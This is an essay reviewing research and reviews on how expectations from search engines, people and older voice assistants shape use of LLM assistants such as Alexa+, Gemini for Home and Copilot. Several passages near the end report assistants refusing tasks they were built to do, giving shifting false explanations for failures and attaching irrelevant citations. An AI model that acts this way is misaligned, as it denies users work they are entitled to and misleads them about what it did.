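Other studies support this. In one study of Microsoft's Copilot, half the participants had used voice assistants, yet they most often compared Copilot to a search engine. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) examined how 16 people sought help with software such as PowerPoint and Excel. Ten began with a general question such as "how to do correlation in Microsoft excel", which the researchers classed as a search query. Only two broke the task into steps and got what they wanted. One participant saw no need for guidance on prompting because "I knew what to search for."

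According to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), students most often used ChatGPT for quick look-ups, asking short direct questions or pasting in their homework. But they learned to narrow down the answer by adding details to a question, such as a known starting value in a maths problem. With a search engine, by contrast, people put more of their effort into choosing among results.

The evidence for search engines has weaknesses too. Someone who asks "how to animate in PowerPoint" might be treating the system like Google, but might equally be asking what they would ask a colleague. The idea of a "super searcher" doesn't necessarily come from search engines either. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed imagined rules that match keywords to databases, which describes the old Alexa about as well as it describes Google. Desai and Twidale found that Alexa users were already comparing it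 to a search engine when they looked up facts, so some people may have combined their ideas of the two long before they tried ChatGPT.

The crowd workers allow a more direct comparison, because Liu and colleagues asked the same people about search engines and assistants. Expectations correlated about as weakly with search engine use (−0.099 and −0.102) as with assistant use, but behaviour was much more strongly linked to search engine use. People who searched daily wrote prompts nearly three times as long as those who rarely searched, spent twice as long writing them and kept closer to the wording of the assigned task. Their later prompts were also more similar to one another, a pattern the researchers had claimed for assistant users.

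Even so, habits learned from search engines seem an unlikely explanation for this, because search engines work well with a few well-chosen keywords, and a median prompt of 60 characters is roughly ten words. People who search every day may be more thorough, or more used to the kind of research these tasks required.

These two backgrounds would also mislead users in different ways. Someone who thinks of a generative assistant as a better Alexa may not ask it for help with a decision, while someone who thinks of it as a better Google will ask it all sorts of questions but may assume that every sentence in the answer has a source. If search engines are the stronger influence, too much trust in the answers is a bigger problem than too few questions.

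### Talking to it like a person

Users also bring expectations from talking to other people, a habit even older than searching the web. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), people without expertise in AI tried to improve a chatbot by writing instructions for the LLM behind it. Their experience of instructing other people got in the way, because they expected the model to take instructions as a person would. They also quickly generalized from a single success or failure. This is reasonable with a colleague, who will probably do tomorrow what they understood today, but an LLM may respond quite differently to a slight change in wording.

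People also judge what a model can do as if it were human. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 subjects and kinds of task, of people who saw a model get one question right or wrong and then judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, probably because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it could not answer.

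*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes two findings that suggest where these judgements come from. Vafa and colleagues found that people were good at using a human's performance on one task to predict performance on another, but poor at doing the same for an LLM. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto LLMs. For example, we assume that someone who can explain tax law can also count the letters in a word, which is a safe assumption about people.

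Experience with Alexa should discourage people from assuming that a system good at one thing is good at another, since they may have heard it recite an encyclopedia entry and then fail to understand a follow-up question. If people make that assumption about LLMs anyway, then either fluent conversation overrides what they learned from the old assistants, or they took the lesson to be about Alexa and not about machines in general. We can't tell which, because none of these experiments separated people by their use of voice assistants.

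A survey of metaphors suggests that Americans increasingly compare AI to humans. From May 2023 to August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like", and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers for *From tools to thieves*. "Search engine" and "assistant" are both among the 20 main types of answer. An "assistant" could be Siri or a human, so the label doesn't show which one people meant. Over the period, though, the answers made AI sound 34 per cent more human on an automated measure, and 41 per cent warmer.

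Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, come closest to letting people choose among these comparisons. They interviewed 16 regular users of generative AI before and after four search tasks, and asked them to think aloud during the tasks. Six compared the system to people, including junior assistants, experts, co-workers and salesmen. More compared it to other technologies, including digital assistants, rule-based chatbots and phone autocomplete. Some thought a generative system was a more powerful search engine, while others thought the two could not be compared.

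The 16 participants, mostly designers and computer scientists, were unusually well informed, yet they still contradicted themselves. One explained that the system calculates which word is likely to come next, but then described it as finding material in a database and assembling an answer. Eleven were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce a response.

It is therefore doubtful that one source of expectations dominates. Alexa users changed their comparisons to suit the task, and users of generative systems seem just as flexible. A person might draw on experience with Google when asking about mortgage rates, on human conversation when asking for advice about a divorce, and on Alexa when switching off the lights from the sofa. Most of this research involves people typing at a computer, where the old voice assistants probably influence expectations least.

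### Earlier chatbots

By 2026, many people also bring expectations from the generative AI they used the year before. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026) observed 26 people using tools that create 3D models from written descriptions. In earlier studies, casual users learning unfamiliar 3D software often went to Google or YouTube first, but these participants went straight to writing prompts. Casual users wrote conversational prompts averaging 35 words, while professionals' prompts averaged 83 words and specified details such as dimensions and materials. Four participants asked ChatGPT to write or improve their prompts.

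Experience with LLMs can lower expectations as well as raise them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) showed frequent LLM users actions that an AI agent might take on their behalf. One participant liked the proposals but doubted that the agent could carry them out, because of what she had seen such systems do before. People gave up on Siri after a few failures through the same kind of reasoning. LLMs have improved so quickly that a judgement based on a 2023 model may now be about as misleading as one based on Alexa.

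Carry-over from command-based assistants should therefore be weakest among people who use chatbots every day and strongest among those whose only regular contact with an LLM is through a smart speaker, who may not know they are using one. Researchers have mostly recruited chatbot users. Degachi and colleagues required regular use, and everyone Zhang and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues are the exception, reporting that more than a quarter of their participants had never used a chatbot before.

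### What a wrong expectation costs

An expectation from an old system does harm only if it leads to a worse result on the new one. The best evidence that this happens comes from an experiment with systems that were not LLM chatbots. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, built three systems to answer questions about business travel expenses. One immediately gave the best match from a set of answers. Another took the user through a fixed series of questions before answering. The third asked follow-up questions only when they seemed necessary from what the user had written.

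The researchers analysed data from 63 people, each of whom had three conversations with one system. Beforehand, participants rated their agreement with eight statements about what a chatbot can understand and how it responds, for example that it recognises only keywords, or that a vague question is fine because it will ask for details. They received no instructions on how to talk to the system.

People disagreed widely about what to expect, and the effect of an expectation depended on the system they got. Those who expected a longer exchange, or an answer tailored to their own case, were less likely to succeed with the system that answered immediately. Those who expected to start vaguely and narrow things down did better with the system that asked a series of questions. The belief that a chatbot recognises only keywords, which is close to what many Siri users concluded, affected how usable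 people found two of the three systems.

With about 20 people per system, these results are rough. Vanderlyn and colleagues also made 120 comparisons, testing eight expectations against five outcomes for each of three systems. Twenty-seven were significant, where chance would give about six, so some of the effects are probably real even if any particular one might not be. The experiment does not show where the expectations came from. Liu and colleagues' work supports the first half of the argument, that old systems shape expectations, and this experiment supports the second, that wrong expectations lead to worse results, but no one has followed the same people through both.

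The experiment also shows how quickly people can drop an expectation. After three short conversations with the system that answered immediately, its users had largely stopped believing that a chatbot would help them clarify a vague question, and their average rating for that belief had fallen by 2.35 points. When a ChatGPT response disappointed the crowd workers, their next prompt tended to be longer and to use more varied words, though Liu and colleagues note that they may have been elaborating rather than trying a new approach.

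People who used the system with the fixed series of questions did not change their views significantly, even though more than half of their conversations failed. Vanderlyn and colleagues think the system had confirmed their low expectations. Users of the adaptive system changed their minds on only two points, both in its favour, and otherwise carried on as before, because it worked with whichever style they brought.

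A generative assistant resembles the adaptive system in this respect. It accepts keywords, clipped commands and full sentences, and usually responds sensibly to each, so users can keep a habit like the two-step workaround for the office lights indefinitely.

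## Underestimating what the system can do

Users who believe an assistant can do only a short list of things never make the request that would prove them wrong, so this belief is even harder to change than the office lights workaround.

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a person who told a command-based Google Home speaker that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. The speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that." An LLM could suggest plenty of gifts, but this person has little reason to ask a speaker again.

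A made-up example shows how underestimating an assistant can sustain itself. Suppose a good answer saves five minutes and asking takes one minute. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than 1 in 5. Someone who has heard six refusals in a row might put the chance at 1 in 8, and so doesn't ask. If an upgrade raises the true chance to 8 in 10, their estimate stays at 1 in 8 because they have no new results. Someone who overestimates the assistant keeps asking, hears refusals and lowers their estimate. Experience therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, as long as users can tell when the assistant has failed.

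*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that gives some support for this. People tend to overestimate AI agents, but those who see a system's weaknesses early later underestimate it. People also tend to see voice devices as specialised rather than all-purpose, and their mental models of these devices stay simple.

The loop can break when a child or a visitor asks for something the owner never would, or when the owner has seen ChatGPT do the same thing on a phone. People who blame a failure on their own wording may also rephrase and try again, whereas those who decide the system can't do the task stop asking.

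### A month in 15 homes

For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang put Echo Dots in 15 Baltimore-area homes for four weeks. The 19 participants were aged 66 to 94, and ten had never used a voice assistant. A recorder beside each speaker captured every exchange and the ten seconds after it, so the researchers could hear how people reacted.

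For two weeks, participants had only the ordinary, command-based Alexa. The researchers then added an Alexa add-on program, called a "skill", that sent questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Participants opened it with a phrase such as "Alexa, let's chat" and could then ask follow-up questions without the wake word. Everyone received written instructions with examples, and a researcher phoned each participant to demonstrate the skill.

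Only four of the 15 homes tried the skill, mostly on or around the first day, and it accounted for 64 of the month's 2,552 requests. Judging by the study's weekly error figures, that was about 6 per cent of requests in the two weeks when the skill was available. Requests to the skill failed less often than questions people asked Alexa in the usual way (about 31 per cent compared with 43 per cent), and those failures were mainly due to trouble with listening or with opening and closing the skill.

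People gave reasons for this other than underestimating the skill. Those who had not tried it said it was hard to get into. One 75-year-old man, who had used Alexa before, called it "too complicated, too cumbersome" and found the idea of an artificial conversation repugnant, but he did not say he expected it to fail. The loop is also a poor explanation because the researchers had already shown everyone what the skill could do in the phone demonstrations.

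Earlier experience doesn't explain who tried the skill either. In six of the homes, someone had used Siri or Alexa before the study, and two of those six tried the skill, as did two of the nine homes where nobody had. If years of using command-based assistants were holding people back, the experienced homes should have been less willing to try it. But with so few homes, one more household either way would change the comparison, and by the third week even the newcomers had used the old Alexa for two weeks.

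About one request in four failed over the month. On 130 occasions Alexa heard the words correctly but replied that it didn't know or couldn't help, and users got only about one in nine of those requests to work on the next attempt. If people had learned which requests worked and kept to them, the failure rate should have fallen, but it stayed between 20 and 30 per cent every week. Excluding misheard speech and users' own slips, failures still showed no clear trend, varying between about 13 and 18 per cent of requests.

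The number of requests did fall, from roughly 925 in the first week to 370 in the last. Some of that drop is surely the novelty wearing off, but it also suggests that new users who meet many refusals may talk to the assistant less. Someone who has stopped talking to a speaker is unlikely to notice that it has improved.

The clearest case of underestimation involved the old Alexa. One man asked for "a 10-minute warning", and Alexa started a timer. His wife, talking over the confirmation, told him he needed to say "timer for 10 minutes", even though his own wording had already worked. He repeated the request her way, and they ended up with two timers.

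Her husband tended to expect too much and once asked Alexa to "play the history of Tony Bennett". Another woman, who had several Alexa devices at home, both underestimated and overestimated Alexa. She habitually told it to stop talking when there was no need, and she tried to control lamps that weren't connected to it. Mahmood and colleagues think such overcautious habits probably come from past errors, but they didn't test this.

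One participant, a 73-year-old who had never used a voice assistant before the study, became fluent with the ChatGPT skill. In an early conversation she asked for help falling asleep and received a list of tips. She began to ask why the room should be dark, but Alexa cut her off. The skill did not end the conversation when she said "nothing else, thank you", so she had to say "Alexa, stop". In another conversation, which the researchers present as the result of practice, she asked whether extreme heat was natural, then requested a story and music to help her relax, and had to repeat herself only once.

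She had no difficulty thinking of things to ask, but she had trouble with ending the conversation and with timing. "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough," she said. Her case is good evidence that an older person can adjust quickly, but weaker evidence about people who have used Alexa for ten years, because she had only two weeks of habits to unlearn.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that many of the older adults treated the assistant as a "fixed-function device" and couldn't tell its standard abilities from the new ones. This finding is hard to separate from the assistant's design. People got the old Alexa unless they said "let's chat", so anyone who believed the speaker could do only a limited set of things without that phrase was right. Products such as Alexa+ remove that obstacle because they need no special phrase.

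### What changes once people ask

An earlier laboratory study by the same research group gives a better idea of what the people who never tried the skill were missing. *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results for the 20 people who talked to ChatGPT through an Echo speaker. The researchers recruited them around an American university campus, and their average age was 26. They used the assistant to diagnose an imaginary illness, plan a free afternoon in Edinburgh and debate whether universities should have their own police forces.

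On 307 occasions, Alexa captured only part of a participant's request, interrupted them or transcribed the wrong words. ChatGPT still worked out what the person wanted in all but 58 of these cases (19 per cent). When one participant asked about the Makars Mash Bar and what it served, Alexa transcribed this as a question about "the makers Nascar what they deserve", but ChatGPT still described the bar. In 12 of the 58 failures, ChatGPT apologised and asked the person to clarify.

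The researchers counted a request as understood if ChatGPT had identified what the person meant. They did not check whether its answers were correct, so the 81 per cent figure measures comprehension, not reliability. It may also be too high for older users. In the homes, Alexa only partly heard three requests, and all three went wrong. In the laboratory, about 9 per cent of partly heard requests did. Mahmood and colleagues suspect that slower or more broken speech gives the model less information, though they warn against concluding much from so few cases.

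Even so, this removes one of the main reasons for keeping requests short. Extra words can help an LLM by giving it context to infer the part it missed.

The laboratory participants adjusted within a single session, which averaged 33 minutes of conversation. They asked vague follow-up questions and expected the assistant to handle them. When it crashed, they became more careful. One person who had asked "where can I get dinner?" specified "near National Museum of Scotland" the next time. Once the assistant was working again, participants generally went back to being vague. A few restarted the whole task after a crash, although the assistant had kept the conversation. They may have been falling back on habits they had learned from using Siri, but people also repeat themselves to a friend after a phone call drops.

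These participants knew they were talking to an LLM, practised beforehand and had tasks to complete. They show that people can adjust within about an hour once they have a reason to ask, but not whether they would think of asking at home. The same limitation applies to *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), in which older adults averaged 19.4 turns and six minutes per session over 473 sessions with a voice agent. These exchanges were much longer than a command like "set a timer", but the sessions had set purposes, such as check-ins and memory exercises, so participants didn't have to come up with a request.

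### What Amazon's averages hide

Amazon has far more data than any of these researchers, and what it has published suggests that users adjust quickly. Moz Thomas, an Amazon director responsible for Prime benefits, told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that customers were talking to Alexa "two times more than previously", which could mean twice or three times as much. This was in March, a month after Alexa+ became available across the United States. He said that use was still growing each week, when it would normally level off once the novelty passed. Customers also used Alexa+ for recipes five times more than the old version, and made more purchases through it.

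An average like this can't show who changed or how. If ten households each make ten requests a week, the average doubles when one household starts making 110 and the other nine carry on as before. It also doubles if every household makes ten extra requests to set timers, or ten extra requests for career advice. Only the last case would mean that people in general had dropped the old expectation.

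At least some of the growth in use comes from older features. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, said in July 2025 that people were making more use of "traditional features" such as music, according to *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (Del Rey, 2025).

Thomas also didn't say what "previously" refers to. The figure is informative if Amazon compared the same customers before and after the switch. But if it compared Alexa+ users with everyone who had used the old Alexa, part of the difference could come from enthusiasts switching first.

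A count of interactions also means something different on the new system. A request for the weather used to be one exchange, whereas a conversation about dinner might be ten. Failures add to the count too. Zubatiy and colleagues gave command-based speakers to 26 pairs of older adults, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, and at first treated frequent use as the main sign of success. Some of the heaviest users turned out to be unhappy, because many of their "interactions" were repeated attempts at the same request. In a related trial of medication reminders with seven pairs, about 38 per cent of interactions came from misunderstandings. Users should need fewer retries with an LLM, but they still need some. Several times, Del Rey had to say Alexa's name again mid-conversation because the assistant had mistaken a pause for the end.

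The recipe figure is more useful because it is about what people asked for. But Thomas gave no starting point, so a fivefold rise could mean that recipes went from one in a thousand requests to five in a thousand.

Thomas said, without giving figures, that most customers on the Alexa+ website have long conversations in which they share opinions, weigh personal decisions or brainstorm. Some do this on Echo devices too, but Amazon sees more "quick, utilitarian" requests there, such as playing music or ordering household goods. The assistant is the same in both places, so this difference would make sense if the familiar speaker brings back old habits and the unfamiliar website does not. It also resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that frequent assistant users had slightly lower expectations for help with decisions. But people may also prefer to discuss personal decisions somewhere other than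 the kitchen, and those who seek out the website may already be keener on AI.

### Carry-over or lack of interest?

Nobody outside the companies that make the new generative speakers seems to have published a large log of what people ask them at home. Even a complete log wouldn't distinguish people who think the speaker can't plan a week's meals from people who don't want it to, because neither group would ask for meal plans.

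To tell carry-over from lack of interest, researchers could give owners a list of tasks and ask whether their speaker could do each one and whether they would want it to. Carry-over would show up as tasks that owners want done but wrongly believe the speaker can't do. The researchers could then demonstrate those tasks and follow the owners for a few months. If a false belief was stopping owners from asking, they should start using the speaker for these tasks and continue. If they weren't interested, they would learn that the speaker can do the tasks but still not ask for them.

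The Baltimore study came close to the second half of this test. People saw a demonstration of the skill and still didn't use it, which suggests that they found it inconvenient and weren't interested. But the researchers didn't ask beforehand what participants wanted or thought possible, and the awkward opening phrase would have put off some who were interested.

Researchers could also ask what the same people use other AI tools for. Someone who plans meals with ChatGPT on a phone but uses a generative speaker only for timers clearly wants the help and knows that an LLM can give it. An interviewer could find out whether this person doubts that the speaker can plan meals or just prefers to see recipes on a screen. Comparing such users with people new to voice assistants would show whether the doubt comes from years of using the older ones.

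Zubatiy and colleagues have begun a study that could answer part of this. They are putting Echo Dots in the apartments of older adults in an assisted living community. Each device has Alexa's standard features plus Robin, an LLM-based companion that starts a conversation twice a day at times the resident chooses. The researchers record the two kinds of interaction separately, so they will be able to see whether residents who chat freely with Robin still give Alexa short commands, and whether that changes over time. The study has no results yet.

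Any such test must also check what the speaker can actually do, because a generative assistant can still act only through a limited list of functions. Alexa+ could not book Del Rey a table at a new sushi restaurant because at the time it could make reservations only through OpenTable, and the restaurant used another service. The assistant can also refuse tasks it is supposed to do. The screen of Del Rey's Echo Show advertised help with choosing a lunch spot, but the first time Del Rey asked for it, Alexa+ claimed it couldn't help. Del Rey, who was reporting on the product, kept going, but an owner who had given up on the old Alexa years before and was trying the new one for the first time might reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

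## Why the same words may no longer give the same result

Users of command-based assistants expected words that had worked once to keep working. A generative assistant often accepts other wording just as readily, which helps users who forget what they named a lamp, but the same words may work one day and fail the next.

In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Daniel Wroclawski describes testing Alexa+ at home. He no longer had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light" and could ask for the light over the sink to get the same lamp. He also uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, and Alexa+ recalled the exact ingredients and measurements. But when he asked for the same recipe two weeks later, Alexa+ couldn't find it without extra prompting.

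### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from how an LLM produces each token. The model first gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The sum on the bottom covers all possible tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that developers set.

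Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^1$ about 2.7, so the first token has a probability of 20.1 out of 22.8, or 88 per cent, and the second has 12 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles both scores before exponentiation, and the split becomes 98 to 2. Raising it to 2 makes the split 73 to 27.

If a program runs the same input twice at a temperature of 1, drawing a token at random each time, the two tokens will differ about 21 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they will differ about 3.5 per cent of the time.

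Most of these differences are harmless, like whether a reply begins with "OK" or "Sure". They matter when the token is part of a function request, such as the name of a room, but there a good model usually gives one token nearly all the probability. Developers can also lower the temperature or block tokens that would break the required format, but a correctly formatted request can still name the wrong lamp. Neither Amazon nor Google seems to have published the temperature its assistant uses.

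Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same command can give different results. The user's words are only part of the model's input, which may also include the conversation so far, the time, a list of devices, and facts the assistant has stored about the household. This context is useful because "turn them back on" should mean different things after different conversations, but it can also change the input when a person repeats a command word for word.

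A request can also fail when the assistant loses the context of the conversation. Gemini for Home sometimes failed to retain which lights a conversation was about, so a request to turn the living room lights back on could fail shortly after the user had turned them off. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google fixed this in late November 2026.

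Updates are another source of variation. Engineers changed command-based assistants too, but editing the code that handled timers usually didn't affect lamps. Retraining or replacing an LLM can change its response to any request. Even an improvement can look like inconsistency. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that, after another November update, Gemini for Home can ask which device the user means when several match, where it might previously have guessed. Someone who says "turn on the lamp" every evening and has been getting the right lamp by luck may now be asked which lamp they mean.

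Amazon and Google also each use more than one model, so a slight change in wording could send a request to a different one. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences on a company's servers can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

### What a small failure rate does to a day

A generative assistant can be right nearly every time and still feel unreliable. Suppose each command works 97 per cent of the time and a household gives 20 commands a day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 work is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54 per cent, so something goes wrong on nearly half of all days. At 99 per cent per command, the chance of a day without failures rises to 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it reaches 98 per cent.

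Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If they all came from day-long internet outages, the same 97 per cent average would mean 97 days in 100 without a failure. If they all came from one daily command that failed 60 per cent of the time, while the other 19 always worked, only 40 days in 100 would be free of failures, but the household would at least know which command to avoid. Scattered failures are harder to learn from because they don't show which words to stop using.

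Scattered failures should be easier to fix by asking again, though. The recordings from the Baltimore homes showed that repeating a request rarely worked when the old Alexa had heard it correctly but said it couldn't help. If a failure is due to chance, the same words will probably work the second time.

Repeating a request doesn't always give a different result, because the failed exchange becomes part of the context for the next attempt. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue describes trying to order Thai food in the summer of 2026. Alexa+ asked whether he wanted to use Grubhub or Uber Eats. He answered "Grubhub" several times, but Alexa+ kept telling him that the restaurant was available on both.

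### Coffee, lights and timers

The best-known account of the new assistants' unreliability is Tuohy's (2025) article for The Verge, *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*. She writes that ever since she upgraded to Alexa+, it had failed to reliably run the routine (a saved set of actions that one phrase can start) for her Bosch coffee machine. It gave a different reason for failing almost every time.

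Tuohy often found the old assistants frustrating, but they nearly always turned on the lights if she used the exact names. She found the new ones less consistent with lights, timers, weather reports, music and routines, based on her own testing and many forum posts. She writes that both Amazon and Google had acknowledged problems with basic tasks. But at that point she had used Google's new voice assistant only in controlled demonstrations, so her first-hand evidence is about Alexa+.

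She also found that Alexa+ could handle requests the old Alexa could not. When she said she wanted a room dimmer and warmer, it adjusted the lights and the thermostat. Setting up a routine by voice was also much easier than in the Alexa app, though the routine then ran less dependably.

When Tuohy asked for an explanation, Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, pointed to the randomness in LLMs. He also suggested that the new assistants have more chances to make a mistake, because an LLM has to write a whole function request in exactly the right form.

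The coffee machine routine failed repeatedly, which suggests a lasting fault, perhaps in the connection between Alexa+ and the machine. If randomness were the main problem, the routine should work on most mornings and fail on a few. If there is a lasting fault, randomness would explain only why Alexa+ gave different explanations for the failures.

Pogue had a similar problem with music. He asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got a different jazz recording. When he complained, Alexa+ played another wrong one, and the third attempt produced silence. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ had listed his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. Removing the account and adding it again fixed the problem. The cause was the same throughout, but the assistant behaved differently each time. An older assistant with the same fault would probably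 have failed in the same way each time, which would have made the fault easier to find.

The other academic, Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that his research had also found the newer assistants less reliable. He doubted they would ever match the old technology's accuracy on commands, which he put at 100 per cent. That figure is too high, since about one request in four failed in the Baltimore homes.

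Wroclawski's experience was much better than Tuohy's. He had been using Alexa+ since October 2025, and voice control of his home was perhaps his favourite feature. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. He could give several commands in one sentence, and it understood his five-year-old son through the pauses and repeated words that used to confuse the old Alexa.

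He still ran into inconsistencies. At first, Alexa+ did not recognise his motorised kitchen curtain, although he had added it in the app. Weeks later, it suddenly began opening and closing the curtain on request. It got his home address wrong when he tried to order an Uber, but gave the correct one when he asked for it. His review described the controls in the Alexa phone app as "buggy". Forkast later cited the review as evidence that Alexa+'s controls in general were buggy, which makes it sound more critical than it was.

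The two reviewers may disagree partly because they had different experiences with the old Alexa. Wroclawski's had become so much less reliable over the years that he had started moving his home to other systems. Tuohy was comparing Alexa+ with an assistant that generally did what she asked.

### Later tests and Google's repairs

Reviews from 2026 also disagree. Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half of them right. This is the only count in any of these reviews, but it is weak evidence about whether the same words give the same result, because Pogue did not run the list on the old Alexa. Many of the tasks also came from Amazon's list of things to try, including custom songs and podcasts, which the old Alexa never offered. Calendar commands worked flawlessly. Amazon told Pogue that most customers did not have his experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

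Martin Thalberg's complaint is closer to the old expectation. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he describes a week with the early-access version of Alexa+ in Germany, after years with the old Alexa and several Echo devices. The lights responded slowly, and Alexa+ mixed up rooms and groups of devices or no longer recognised them. On one occasion, he named a lamp and the brightness he wanted, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He called it an unpredictable remote control and went back to the old Alexa. He preferred being told plainly that it couldn't help to getting a wrong guess.

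This is only one home, and the assistant was still in early access. But Thalberg shows what can happen when a user holds the old expectation firmly. He soon noticed the problem, because the heating responded when he asked for light. He accepted that AI is good at open questions, but he gave up the whole assistant because it failed at the commands he had bought it for. Users' reactions to discovering that this expectation is wrong may therefore do more harm than being misled by it.

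Gemini for Home followed a rougher path, though it had improved by late 2026. In June, Pero (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, still found it "deflating" on Google's first new smart speaker in six years. At the end of October, Google released a large set of fixes for an assistant that had been struggling, according to Diaz (2026), in *Gemini acting funny?*

The two November updates indicate some of what had been going wrong. In the first, Google promised better handling of complex commands, fewer unhelpful refusals, and faster timers and alarms. It also fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not actually set a sleep timer, an error a user might not notice until the music failed to stop. The second update corrected a fault in which Gemini wrongly reported that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music. It also finished rolling out faster responses to common smart home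 commands for early-access users.

Some users noticed the difference. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) describes a Reddit discussion started by someone who had put off the upgrade and expected it to be horrible, but found it great. Another user said their devices had gone from unusable to usable. Steele's colleague Brady Snyder agreed that timers and light controls suddenly felt quick.

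Most of this praise, however, is for speed. A faster assistant is more pleasant to use, but it doesn't necessarily do the same thing each time, and other people in the discussion still complained of inconsistency and mistakes. Several suspected that Google had made the old Google Assistant worse so that Gemini would look better. Steele found no proof of that motive, but Google did remove features from Google Assistant in 2024 and again in 2025, so the Assistant of late 2026 is a reduced product to compare Gemini with. Google plans to retire Google Assistant from home devices in August 2027, after which even that comparison won't be possible on them.

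None of these reviewers measured consistency, which would require giving the old and new assistants the same list of commands repeatedly. A tester would need to give each assistant about 760 commands to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 97 per cent success rate from a 99 per cent one. At 20 commands a day, that would take more than five weeks per assistant. A tester can find serious problems in a week, as Thalberg did, but can't measure the small differences in reliability that determine whether a household has a failure every other day or once a week.

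When the generative assistants arrived, they were probably less consistent at simple commands than their predecessors, at least in some homes. Google's had probably improved by the end of 2026. It is unknown how large the gap was or whether it has closed.

### What people expect when they ask again

The reviewers noticed the inconsistency because they were looking for it. Seymour and colleagues studied what ordinary users expect by asking 20 students with experience of conversational AI to use Microsoft's Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser. The students looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend visit with transport, a museum and a restaurant. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers asked them why they believed Copilot had given each answer.

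The students generally felt that rewording a question would change the answer. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources on the topic hadn't changed. The researchers call this belief common but don't say how many students held it, and the student they quote hesitated, saying "maybe" several times. A few students had noticed that results could vary, and one compared Copilot's worse moments to someone "having a bit of a moment".

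This expectation is almost exactly what people learned from command-based assistants, but these students probably didn't get it there, because they mostly thought of Copilot as a search engine. They were right that it searches the web, but they mistakenly assumed that the same search results must lead to the same summary, when an LLM writes a new one each time.

The students gave contradictory advice on how to write a prompt. Some included as much detail as possible because they thought a detailed prompt produced a detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed things in long ones. They had picked up these rules by trial and error, from friends or on social media, and none mentioned using guidance from the companies that make the assistants.

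Random variation makes it easy for users to invent false rules about wording. Suppose a request works 80 per cent of the time however the user words it. After one failure, the user adds "please be specific" and the request works, as it probably would have anyway. The user concludes that the added phrase helped, while someone who has the same luck after shortening the prompt concludes that fewer words work better. Users could learn much more from this kind of experiment on a command-based assistant, because a phrase that failed even though the device heard it correctly would usually fail again.

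When Copilot didn't return what the students wanted, they often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. Many of Siri's early users had done the same. People who believe that there are right words will naturally take a failure to mean that they haven't found them. Sometimes they're correct, but a user who always accepts the blame will keep rewriting requests that the system can't fulfil, or that it would have got right if the user had sent them again unchanged.

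Someone who expects the same question to always return the same answer also has no reason to check a factual answer by asking again in a separate conversation. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Matching answers prove less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

The students relied instead on citations, the links that Copilot attached to its answers. They trusted these links regardless of which website they led to, and in most cases looked no further once they saw one. One student said they wouldn't visit a cited page if the answer already contained the information they needed.

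Another student did open a link, which Copilot had cited when listing the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The student took the page to be from an NHS trust, part of Britain's public health service. It was about a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "Sage & Thyme" as a memory aid. The student was confused but still thought Copilot's claims were correct because they sounded logical, and began to doubt them only as the interviewer kept asking.

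The students knew that LLMs can make things up, and many said they would check anything with real consequences, usually with a search engine. Since Copilot bases its answers on search results, this could mean checking a claim against the same page it came from. Seymour and colleagues looked through the conversations and found that false citations were as likely to look plausible as errors in the answers.

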